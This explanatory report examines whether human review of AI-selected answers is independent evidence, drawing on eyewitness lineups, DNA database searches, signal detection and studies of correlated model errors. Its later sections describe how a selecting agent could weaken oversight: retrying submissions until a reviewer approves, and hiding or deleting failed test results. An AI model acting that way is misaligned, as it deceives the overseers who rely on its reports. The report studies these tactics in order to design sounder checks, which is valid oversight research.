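# When the AI chooses what the overseer sees: is human verification still independent?

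## How people check AI-selected material, and how a police lineup works

In human verification, a person examines an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. Often the AI has also chosen what the person examines, by picking one answer out of several, gathering the evidence, or writing the summary. The person's approval may still be new evidence that the answer is right, meaning that it changes how likely the answer is to be right for someone who already knows how the AI made its selection. It may also do little more than repeat the AI's choice.

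Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop that makes some customers pay twice when the connection drops during payment. The agent writes five patches (proposed changes to the code), compares them and discards four. It submits the fifth with a summary of the cause, the fix and the tests that now pass. A reviewer reads the summary, looks over the changed lines, finds nothing wrong and approves the patch. The company logs this as a human check. From here on, the agent is called the *selector*, the reviewer is the *judge*, and whatever the judge sees and may choose from or approve is the *candidate set*. In this example, the candidate set is a single patch.

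Some systems already generate several attempts at a task and select one automatically. *SWE-Master* (2026), a report on training software agents, describes generating many patches for one problem and using a verifier to pick the one to submit. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the model makes three or five attempts at a task, depending on the benchmark, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons selects one. This raised the success rate on three sets of software bugs by between 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points. Superconductor, a company that sells software for running coding agents, uses a review agent to compare the finished versions and highlight one for the customer, with reasons, so that the customer need not read them all. OpenAI's Codex instead let the user choose among several responses, according to an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses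 simultaneously*.

Agents are not especially good at choosing a correct attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared how often at least one of several attempts was correct with how often the agent chose a correct one. The second rate was lower whether the agent judged each attempt separately, compared attempts in pairs, or took a majority vote. So the good patch is sometimes among the four that the reviewer never saw.

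Choosing the patch is the agent's most visible selection, but it may also decide which alternatives to show, and a mediocre patch looks better beside two clumsy ones. It selects the evidence when it decides which tests to run and which log lines to quote. If it may merge small changes without review, its own estimate of risk determines which changes a person sees. The agent also chooses how to describe the patch. "Fixes the double charge" and "stops the retry that caused the double charge in our test" could describe the same patch, but a reviewer would probably look harder at the second.

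### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

*Scalable oversight* is the field that studies the hard form of the reviewer's problem, where the AI is better at the task than the person checking it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Oversight is hard to study on a task nobody can do, because nobody can tell whether it worked. Bowman and colleagues therefore adopt *sandwiching*, a design Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which the model beats ordinary people but not experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts or an answer key grade the result at the end. Many experiments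 replace the ordinary person with a weaker AI model, which is cheaper. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests whether that substitution is safe by having both kinds of judge evaluate debates.

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent looking for flaws. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assigned each debater one of two answers, let them argue for three rounds and gave the judge the transcript. In some tasks, only the debaters could read the source article. The judge saw only the passages of it that they quoted, and a tool confirmed that the quotations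 were genuine. The debaters therefore select the evidence in these tasks, though each has a reason to quote what the other left out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a version closer to the payment patch. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge, who can see the solution, decides whether it is correct.

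In *consultancy*, which is debate without the opponent, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position. In experiments, unlike in everyday use, researchers usually assign the answer so that the consultant is right exactly half the time. Kenton and colleagues ran each question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the correct answer and once for an incorrect one, to imitate a worst case in which human feedback cannot distinguish the two. The even split also lets researchers study right and wrong cases with equal statistical power. With this split, the side the consultant argues for carries no information about which answer is correct, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%.

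In *open consultancy* the AI chooses its own answer, as the coding agent does. The term comes from Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024), which describes a training method in which the model picks a side, writes a justification, and receives a reward that depends on how convinced a non-expert is. Kenton and colleagues use the term for the same setup without the training, as this report does below. Roger argues that if the best case for the truth convinces the judge more than the best case for the falsehood, a model trained to convince will argue for the truth even if it has other aims. If the falsehood is at least as easy to argue, the model can win with it every time, whereas a consultant with an assigned answer would still argue for the truth half the time. A commenter on the post doubted that non-expert judges would find the best case for the truth more convincing, since such a judge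 might accept an argument that the square root of 3 is rational about as readily as an argument that it is irrational.

Open consultancy results are also easy to misread. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions with a source article, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images, so a judge who always agreed without reading would have scored the same. Roger saw a related danger in training. A judge who learns to trust the model fully gives it the top reward every time, so the model learns nothing more. The judge should therefore rate the argument as if the model had been assigned its side rather than choosing it.

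That is hard for a reviewer who knows that the agent is usually right. The paper *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two tendencies that make it harder. *Automation bias* is assuming that a machine's solution is correct and giving too little attention to signs that it is not. *Confirmation bias* is the more general habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes.

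### The parts of a lineup

Police have long faced a similar problem when they have a suspect and want to know whether a witness to the crime recognises that person. The simplest procedure is a *showup*, in which officers show the witness one person, usually near the scene and soon after the crime. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), written for American judges, warns that a witness shown only one person may infer that the police believe they have the culprit.

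A *lineup* places a *suspect*, who may be guilty or innocent, among *fillers*, whom the police know to be innocent. In the United States a lineup usually consists of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers, while British lineups commonly have nine faces. A lineup is *culprit-present* if the suspect is guilty and *culprit-absent* if the suspect is innocent. Officers running a real lineup do not know which kind they have, so nearly everything known about error rates depends on experiments in which researchers stage a crime in front of volunteers and know who the culprit is. *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes both kinds from a *blank* lineup, which contains only fillers and tests whether a witness will pick somebody regardless.

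Fillers work only if they are plausible. In a *biased lineup*, someone with no memory of the culprit can pick out the suspect. The National Academies use the case of Uriah Courtney as their example. Two witnesses had told police that the attacker was a white man of about 25 with brown hair and a goatee. Three of the five fillers had no facial hair, and Courtney's goatee stood out most. Both witnesses chose him. The victim at first reported being 60% confident, but was sure by the time of the trial. Courtney served eight years of a life sentence before DNA evidence excluded him. Researchers test for this kind of bias by giving the description and the photographs to *mock witnesses*, people who never saw the culprit, and asking them to guess which person is the suspect. In a fair lineup of six, they should guess correctly about one time in six.

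The instructions given to witnesses also matter. Wells and colleagues argue that witnesses tend to make a *relative judgment*, picking whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit. Someone always does, so witnesses who choose this way never answer "none of these". The remedy is to warn them that the culprit may be absent. In a staged-crime experiment by Malpass and Devine (1981), 78% of witnesses picked someone from a culprit-absent lineup when the researchers had led them to believe that the culprit was there. With the warning, the figure fell to 33%, and 87% of warned witnesses still identified the culprit when he was present. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the warning itself, because the warned witnesses also had an explicit "none of the above" option on their form and the others did not. Some of the 78% would also have done no harm to an innocent suspect, because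 most wrong choices in a fair lineup are fillers.

The last safeguard is an administrator who does not know which person is the suspect, and who tells the witness so. Wells and colleagues describe a robbery case in which a detective believed photograph 3 showed his suspect, James Washington. He had received the wrong picture, and the man in it was not a suspect. The witness picked number 3 anyway. One of the researchers later asked 50 people which man in that array most resembled Washington, and none chose number 3. Wells and colleagues found no plausible explanation except that the detective had steered the witness. After discovering the mistake, the detective made a new array with the right photograph, and the witness identified Washington.

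### The lineup as an experiment

These rules follow from an analogy that Wells and colleagues drew between a lineup and an experiment. The police have a hypothesis, that the suspect is the culprit. They gather materials (the photographs), settle a design (who stands where), instruct a subject (the witness), run the procedure, record the response and reconsider the hypothesis. The flaws that spoil an experiment also spoil a lineup. If the suspect stands out, the witness can guess whom the police suspect, just as a subject in a badly run experiment can guess the hypothesis. If the police record an identification of the suspect but ignore a witness who picked nobody, they are reporting their results selectively.

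On this view the fillers act as controls. A witness who is guessing will often pick a filler, which the police know is an error. A showup lacks this protection, because a guess and a true recognition produce the same "yes". Wells and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits, because an experimenter can recruit more subjects while a crime may have only one witness. They also answer the objection that the police generally have the right person by pointing out that investigators who already know the suspect is guilty do not need the witness.

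### Sensitivity and criterion

A judge may approve wrong answers because of low sensitivity or a low criterion. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell right cases from wrong ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence the judge requires to say yes rather than no, and it can change without affecting sensitivity. For example, a witness who badly wants to help the police may lower the criterion without remembering the face any better.

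Four hypothetical reviewers each see 100 sound patches and 100 faulty ones. Approving a sound patch is a *hit*, and approving a faulty one is a *false alarm*.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 93 | 69 | 1 |
| Strict | 69 | 31 | 1 |
| More sensitive | 93 | 31 | 2 |
| Rubber stamp | 93 | 93 | 0 |

The last column uses a standard model in which each patch gives the reviewer an impression of quality. The impressions of sound and faulty patches form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. To compute it, one converts each rate to its position on a bell curve and subtracts: for the lenient reviewer, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The lenient and strict reviewers are equally able to tell sound patches from faulty ones and differ only in how good a patch must seem before they approve it. Even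 so, the strict reviewer's approval is stronger evidence that a patch is sound, because the strict reviewer approves a sound patch 2.2 times as often as a faulty one, while the lenient reviewer does so only 1.3 times as often. For the rubber stamp the ratio is 1, so its approval provides no evidence about whether the patch is sound.

Plain accuracy can hide all this. If 90 of every 100 patches that reach the reviewers are sound, the rubber stamp is correct about 84% of the time and the strict reviewer 69%. Elasky and colleagues avoid using accuracy as their main measure because it would reward judges who default to one verdict.

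### What the witness and the reviewer share

In both settings, the witness or reviewer judges what another party selected, and other people later treat their "yes" as confirmation. The prosecutor tells the jury that the witness identified the defendant, and the company tells an auditor that a human approved the patch. From the "yes" alone, the jury and the auditor can't tell how readily the same person would have accepted an innocent suspect or a faulty patch from the same selector.

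The review of the payment patch looks most like a showup. There was one candidate, the reviewer knew that the agent favoured it, and there was no filler to pick by mistake. Superconductor's highlighted recommendation is more like a lineup in which the officer points at number 3. Letting the user pick among several responses with none recommended removes that cue, but the model still wrote every candidate, and nobody knows beforehand that any of them is wrong, so a bad choice can't be recognised as an error the way picking a filler can.

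The comparison is weakest on what the witness and the reviewer know independently. A witness has a memory that formed before the police chose anything, and a good lineup draws on that memory. A reviewer who hasn't reproduced the double charge themselves may know about the bug only from the agent's summary.

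## What makes a second check independent

A reviewer who knows about the double charge only from the agent's summary can still give an approval that means something. How much it means depends on how often the same reviewer would have approved a faulty patch that the same agent had chosen to submit. The likelihood ratio (LR) puts a number on this:

LR = P(judge approves | answer right, selection) ÷ P(judge approves | answer wrong, selection)

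P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". "Selection" covers whatever we know about how the answer reached the judge, such as how many answers the selector tried and what it was selecting for.

The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of a 1996 report on DNA evidence, gives the rule for using such a ratio, which is to multiply the odds before the evidence by the ratio to get the odds after it. If the odds were 1 to 2 and the ratio is 10,000, they become 5,000 to 1. When an AI selects the answer, the starting odds already include the AI's skill. If the AI is right nine times in ten, the odds that its answer is correct are 9 to 1 before the review, and they stay at 9 to 1 after it if the reviewer approves every answer.

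An approval is independent evidence if the ratio, calculated for selected answers, is above 1. Full independence also requires that, once we know whether an answer is right, learning how the selector chose it doesn't change the chance that the judge approves it. The judge then does as well on selected answers as on ordinary ones. Many checks probably fall between full independence and a rubber stamp.

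Both definitions hold the truth fixed, since two competent checkers will often agree just because both are right. Survey statisticians have a related distinction. In *On the definition of an informative vs. an ignorable nuisance process*, Bonnéry and Sedransk (2019) propose calling a selection process ignorable if leaving it out of the analysis leads to an equivalent conclusion, and informative otherwise.

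A witness's identification can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the police selected the suspect. In an invented example, a witness picks the culprit from a lineup 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect 5% of the time if the police came to suspect him for reasons unrelated to his looks. The witness is then 12 times as likely to pick the suspect if he is the culprit as if he is innocent. If the odds were even before the lineup, an identification makes it 92% likely that the suspect is the culprit.

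Now suppose the police found the suspect by running a camera image through face-search software. If he is innocent, he was chosen because he looks like the culprit, so the witness picks him 30% of the time. The ratio drops to 2 and the probability of guilt to 67%, although the witness remembers the culprit as well as before. To get back to 92%, the police would need odds of 6 to 1 that the suspect was guilty before the lineup began. A good face search might supply those odds, but then most of the evidence would come from the software.

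### Reusing the selector's evidence

The coding agent ran its tests and submitted a patch that passed them. If the reviewer runs the same tests again, they may find that the agent misreported its results or that a test passes only some of the time. Otherwise, every patch that gets this far will pass again, whether it is sound or has a fault the tests miss, so the second pass has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help the reviewer tell the two apart.

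Reading the summary is a less obvious case of the same thing. The agent picked the log lines that supported its explanation of the bug, and the reviewer believes the explanation because of those lines, so the reviewer's agreement adds no independent evidence.

### Sharing the selector's errors

A judge can use separate evidence and still make mistakes on the same cases as the selector. In the face-search example, the witness never saw the software's output, but the resemblance that caused the software's false match also misleads the witness.

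For two AI models checking the same claims, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept a false one:

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are uncorrelated, 4% of false claims pass both models. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' text answers, 8% do. If one model is the selector and the other the judge, the judge then accepts 40% of the false claims that the selector accepted, twice its usual rate. If the judge still accepts 90% of true claims, the ratio of its acceptance rate for true claims to its rate for false ones falls from 4.5 to 2.25.

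Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on five sets of true and false claims. As many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their answers were false. A common remedy is to pair models from different developers. When the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activations, this pairing cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activations, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors, and each model's own error rate accounts for the rest. Choosing a more accurate judge may therefore help more than choosing a different one. The models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors overlap more when one model judges what another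 has written.

More accurate models may also be less independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

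Hard questions would make errors overlap even among judges with nothing else in common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) accounted for this by estimating how well nine models would do if their votes were independent given the correct label and the item's difficulty. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72%. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or 14% with a finer measure.

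Kohli uses the average correlation between judges' errors, φ, to calculate how many independent votes k judges are equivalent to: k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ). Nine judges with a φ of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. The study counts any disagreement with the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, so some of the shared errors on ambiguous sentences may be defensible readings.

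*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from surprising events, which every sensible forecaster gets wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were also positively correlated, and that prompting the models to reason differently rarely changed this.

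### Searching for what the judge will approve

The selector can also aim for the judge's approval. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The selector has one answer and submits different versions of the case for it until one passes. Suppose too that each version has an independent chance of passing. A wrong answer then fails four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so it gets through within four tries 59% of the time.

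| Versions allowed | Right answer passes | Wrong answer passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance a passed answer is right, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 59% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

The judge is equally careful in every row. A person who sees only the version that passed cannot tell which row applies, so the record of the check should include the number of attempts. A selector may deliberately try versions until one passes, but an automatic loop that revises a submission until a reviewer accepts it has the same effect, even if nobody intends it.

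The ratio falls so sharply because all sixteen versions give the same answer, so if one is wrong, they all are. If the agent instead writes sixteen different patches, each with an independent chance of being sound, it can submit them one at a time until one passes. The odds that the passing patch is sound are then still 4.5 times what they were before the check, however many patches failed first. Real retries probably fall between these two cases. If the agent has misunderstood the bug, all sixteen patches may well be wrong, and the table then gives the better estimate.

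### The dispute over DNA database searches

Forensic scientists have argued over a similar problem since the early 1990s. They disagreed about whether a DNA match found by searching a database is weaker evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected. The police can run such a search when they have DNA from a crime scene but no suspect, comparing it with every profile in the database. One search linked the DNA that cleared Uriah Courtney to a man who lived near the scene.

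A DNA profile records a person's variants at a number of places in the genome, called markers. The *match probability* is the chance that a randomly chosen unrelated person has the same profile as the crime sample. Two committees of the National Research Council thought that finding a match by searching a database called for extra caution. The 1992 committee recommended testing further markers after the search and giving the jury only the match probability for those. The 1996 committee recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles searched, so one in a million would become one in a thousand after a search of 1,000 profiles. It compared the search to repeatedly tossing 20 coins, where getting all heads would be remarkable on the first try but not after a few million. In a database of 14 million profiles, the example in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*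 (2021), the same rule would make a match 14 million times weaker as evidence.

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, argued that the search strengthens the evidence rather than weakening it. The court wants to know whether the suspect left the sample. The evidence is that he matches and the other people in the database do not, and each person ruled out leaves fewer alternatives. Ignoring laboratory errors, the search multiplies the usual likelihood ratio by 1 ÷ P(nobody else in the database is the source, given that the suspect is not). If that probability was 90% before the search, the evidence becomes about 1.1 times as strong. They also imagined a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person matches, that person is certainly the source, but the committee's reasoning would make the match worthless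 because the search was bound to find one.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Multiplying by the size of the database suits the hypothesis that *someone* in it left the sample. Balding and Donnelly showed that if everyone in a database of N people is equally likely beforehand to be the source, the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis is N times smaller than the ratio for the hypothesis that the matching man left the sample. But the first hypothesis also starts out about N times as likely as the second, so the final odds are the same. *Forensic identification* (2012) attributes considerable confusion in the literature to the different likelihood ratios for such hypotheses. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) reports that most journal articles now hold that the mathematics requires no downward adjustment, and that the leading American court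 decisions admit the unadjusted figure. Statisticians agree less about which number a jury should hear.

A database search resembles the sixteen separate patches more than the sixteen versions of one answer, because each profile belongs to a different person and the police cannot keep retesting an innocent man until he matches. The starting odds still matter, and Balding and Donnelly accept that the overall case may be much weaker after a search, because there may be no other evidence against the suspect. DNA can usually overcome low starting odds because match probabilities of one in a trillion are common. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that cruder tests cannot, once the number of people searched is large enough to produce many coincidental matches. A reviewer who passes a fifth of faulty patches is a very crude test compared with DNA matching.

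Testing new markers settles much of the practical disagreement. Nobody selected the suspect for his variants at those markers, so an innocent, unrelated man will match there no more often than anyone else. The 1992 committee would count only the new markers, and Balding and Donnelly would count the old ones too, but the choice hardly matters if the new ones alone have a match probability of one in a billion. It does matter when the crime sample is too small or degraded for more tests, which is partly why both Balding and Donnelly and the 1996 committee objected to the 1992 rule. Retesting the original markers would catch a laboratory mistake but could not rule out a coincidence, and rerunning the agent's tests has much the same limit.

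Evidence that comes after a search is not always new in this sense. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, reject both committees' advice but warn that when a search identifies a suspect, suggestion may taint later evidence. Testimony from a witness who has heard about the DNA match is therefore less independent than a test of a new marker.

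### What a judge can bring from outside

A witness's earlier memory works like an unused marker. The National Academies' guide for judges recommends choosing fillers who fit the witness's description rather than ones who look like the suspect, because the description reflects the memory the witness formed at the scene. But if everything the reviewer knows about the double charge came from the agent, the reviewer can check whether the agent's account is consistent and has little to compare it with. This is the main way the lineup is a misleading model for AI oversight.

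The reviewer can get evidence that doesn't come from the agent. They could write a test from the customers' complaints before opening the patch, because a test written after reading the agent's summary will probably examine the agent's theory of the bug. They could look up the disputed payments in the payment provider's own records, choosing the records themselves, since an agent that supplies genuine documents may still have left out unfavorable ones. They may have expertise, such as knowing that this shop's code tends to fail when two servers handle the same order, but expertise from the same textbooks and forums as the agent's training data may contain the same errors. They can also count the double charges in the weeks after release, which the agent would find hard to dispute, but some customers may have paid twice by then.

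People seem to know things that models do not. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. They took the most common answer of three people as the human answer. Human errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, whose errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. The human answer was right and Sonnet's wrong on 12.7% of the questions. That share may be high because the researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the corresponding share was 8.9%.

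Showing people the model's candidate answers seems to reduce this advantage. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while people who saw up to three of Sonnet's candidates, with reasons, were right 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7% because the second group did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. In the worst case, where every wrong human answer endorsed the model's wrong answer, the likelihood ratio of a human endorsement falls from about 1.2 to 1.05. The comparison is observational, so seeing the candidates may not have caused all of the drop.

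Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's ranking, so people choosing from the list could not have been deferring to it. Yet when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong and another listed candidate was right, people chose the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying models and 16% in a set about values. Perhaps the qualities that led the model to rank an answer first also appealed to people, or the reasons for the wrong answer were better written.

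### When the check is complete

The best argument against worrying about selection is that selection cannot harm a complete check, meaning one that never passes a wrong answer. If someone asks an AI for two numbers that multiply to a given product, they can check the pair it returns by multiplying them. This check works equally well whether the AI tried two pairs or a billion, and however strongly it was optimized for approval. In the retry example, a complete check would reject a wrong answer on all sixteen attempts.

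Machine-checked mathematics comes close to this. In an early case, AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by searching through possible proof steps. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified all three solutions. After a long search, an ordinary reviewer's approval could be very weak evidence, because the search may have found an error that the reviewer misses. But a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules, so more attempts don't make a false theorem more likely to pass unless the checker has a bug.

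Someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one people wanted. For AlphaProof, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean's formal language by hand. If they had left out a condition, Lean would still have accepted a correct proof of the altered problem, and someone would have had to compare the formal statement with the original to notice. If mathematicians write the formal statement before the search begins, it can serve as an independent reference, like the witness's memory. If the AI writes it, the person reading it is doing only an ordinary check and may overlook a missing condition.

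A very good but imperfect check may also fail under a large search. Suppose it passes a wrong answer once in a million attempts. After 10,000 independent attempts at the same wrong answer, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. A pass is then only about 100 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, down from about a million times. That is still strong evidence, but a selector with more computing power can weaken it further by making more attempts.

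Someone could in principle prove that the payment patch never charges a customer twice for the same order. The proof would need a formal description of what the payment provider does when a connection drops. If the agent wrote that description, the reviewer would have to check it against the provider's documents or a real dropped connection before concluding from the proof that real customers won't be charged twice.

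## Theoretical models of a selector that wants approval

The selector in the retry example had one answer and kept resubmitting it. Mathematicians and economists have modelled many other selectors, including algorithms designed only to help and advocates who hide whatever hurts their case. Their models give exact conditions under which the judge's choice still adds something.

### A helpful selector that makes mistakes

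*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models an algorithm that ranks n items and shows the top k to a person, who picks one and cannot go back to the others. The algorithm and the person share the goal of choosing the best item. The algorithm decides alone if k is 1, and the person decides alone if k is n.

Each party ranks the items with some error. In the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, the probability of a ranking is

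P(ranking) = e^(−φd) ÷ Z

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is the party's accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if there are three patches, A, B and C, from best to worst, and φ is 0.69, each extra pair in the wrong order halves the probability.

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 8/21 |
| ACB, BAC | 1 | 4/21 each |
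| BCA, CAB | 2 | 2/21 each |
| CBA | 3 | 1/21 |

Either party working alone ranks patch A first in 12 cases out of 21, and so picks it 57.1% of the time. With a shortlist of two, the algorithm shows A and B in 12 cases out of 21, shows A and C in 6, and drops A in 3. A person who ranks independently prefers A to B in 14 cases out of 21 and A to C in 16. Together, the algorithm and the person therefore pick A with probability (12/21 × 14/21) + (6/21 × 16/21), or 59.9%. This is higher because the person picks A after the algorithm ranked it second in 20% of all cases, and rejects A after the algorithm ranked it first in only 17%. Donahue and colleagues proved that in this model, a shortlist of two always does better than either party alone, however many items there are, if the two parties are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

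The gain disappears if the person is *anchored*, meaning that the algorithm's ranking pulls on their own. Donahue and colleagues give the algorithm's ranking a weight between 0 and 1, and the true ranking the rest, when they count the person's misplaced pairs. For the three patches, the formula gives these results:

| Weight on the algorithm's ranking | Chance that the pair picks A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% |
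| 0.25 | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 47.6% |

An anchoring weight of a quarter is enough to cancel the benefit. At full weight, the person takes the algorithm's first choice two times in three whether it is right or wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, compared with 1.8 when they rank independently. The rest of the time they switch to the second choice, regardless of whether the first was right, so the pair does worse than the algorithm alone. Donahue and colleagues proved that full anchoring has this effect for a shortlist of any length and any levels of accuracy. Hiding the algorithm's order, as Shi and colleagues did, does not remove the errors that the person and the algorithm share for other reasons.

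The proof that shortlists help assumes that the algorithm and the person are equally accurate, but in scalable oversight the selector is usually more accurate. Suppose φ is 1.3 for the algorithm and 1 for the person, with three items and independent errors. The algorithm alone then picks the best item 74% of the time, the person alone 67%, and the pair 71%. If the person is more accurate by the same margin, the pair does very slightly better than the person alone. Donahue and colleagues found the same asymmetry across a range of values. It arises because a better algorithm mostly helps get the best item onto the list, while a better person helps get it picked. On this model, a company whose agent is clearly better than its reviewers should let the agent choose. But the model counts every wrong pick as equally bad, so it misses the benefit of a reviewer who chooses slightly worse patches on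 average but stops the occasional disastrous one.

### A selector that hides bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who earns a commission and knows several facts about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check whatever he says. Milgrom shows that the buyer can get the salesman to reveal every fact by assuming the worst about anything he leaves out.

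The same reasoning applies to the coding agent if it can omit test results but not forge them. Suppose the reviewer knows that the agent ran ten tests. If the reviewer assumes that missing results are passes, an agent with nine passes and one failure will hide the failure. If the reviewer instead counts missing results as failures, the agent gains nothing by hiding a failure and looks worse if it hides a pass. The reviewer is also right to count them this way, because an agent with another pass to show would have shown it.

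Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the judge can tell that something is missing. Without these conditions, the salesman in his model reports the facts that favour him and withholds the rest. Dye studied the simplest case of this kind in 1985, in which the sender may or may not have a single piece of evidence. A sender with bad enough evidence stays silent and is mistaken for one who has none. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know whether the agent ran a stress test can't tell whether a missing result was withheld or never existed.

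*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) extends this to large datasets. The sender can drop any observations but cannot invent new ones, and the receiver knows what the sender wants. If the receiver also knows how much data the sender started with, every attempt to mislead fails, as in Milgrom's model. If the receiver doesn't know this, the sender can delete observations until the rest look like a complete dataset from a better situation.

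Suppose that sound patches pass 90% of a large pool of tests and faulty ones pass 60%. An agent with a sound patch runs 100 tests and reports 90 passes and 10 failures. An agent with a faulty patch runs 150, gets 90 passes and 60 failures, and deletes 50 of the failures. Both reports then show 90 passes and 10 failures. A reviewer who knew that the second agent had run 150 tests would see that 50 results were missing and could count them as failures.

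The receiver in Gao's model knows that some reports omit data and discounts all reports accordingly. This hurts honest senders who have good news or little data, since they disclose everything and still face suspicion, while senders with bad news and a lot of data benefit. The less certain the receiver is about the original amount of data, the more senders can imitate others. A testing system that reports the total number of runs could therefore help a reviewer more than a longer selection of results would.

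### When selected evidence is better than random evidence

Selection does not always destroy information. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of results drawn at random. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an examiner who can choose questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a larger batch. If the candidate picks the questions and still answers badly, the examiner learns a lot.

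Suppose an agent measures a patch's speed five times and shows a reviewer only the highest result. Each measurement equals the true speed plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the five is on average 1.16 too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.67. If the reviewer knows how the result was selected, they can subtract 1.16 and get a more precise estimate than one random measurement would give, though the average of all five would be better still, with a standard deviation of 0.45. A reviewer who mistakes the result for a random measurement will overestimate the speed by 1.16 on average.

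Di Tillio and colleagues proved a general condition for when selection helps the judge. It uses the *reverse hazard rate*, which is the probability density at a given result divided by the chance of a result that high or lower. Selection always helps if this rate is *log-supermodular*, meaning that the rate for a good product grows relative to the rate for a bad one as the result gets higher. If the relative rate falls instead, selection always hurts. Selection helps when the noise is normal, because normal noise is log-supermodular in this sense. With exponential noise, where most measurements are close to the minimum and a few are far above it, the judge learns less from the best of five measurements than from a single random one, because the best of five has a standard deviation 1.21 times as large.

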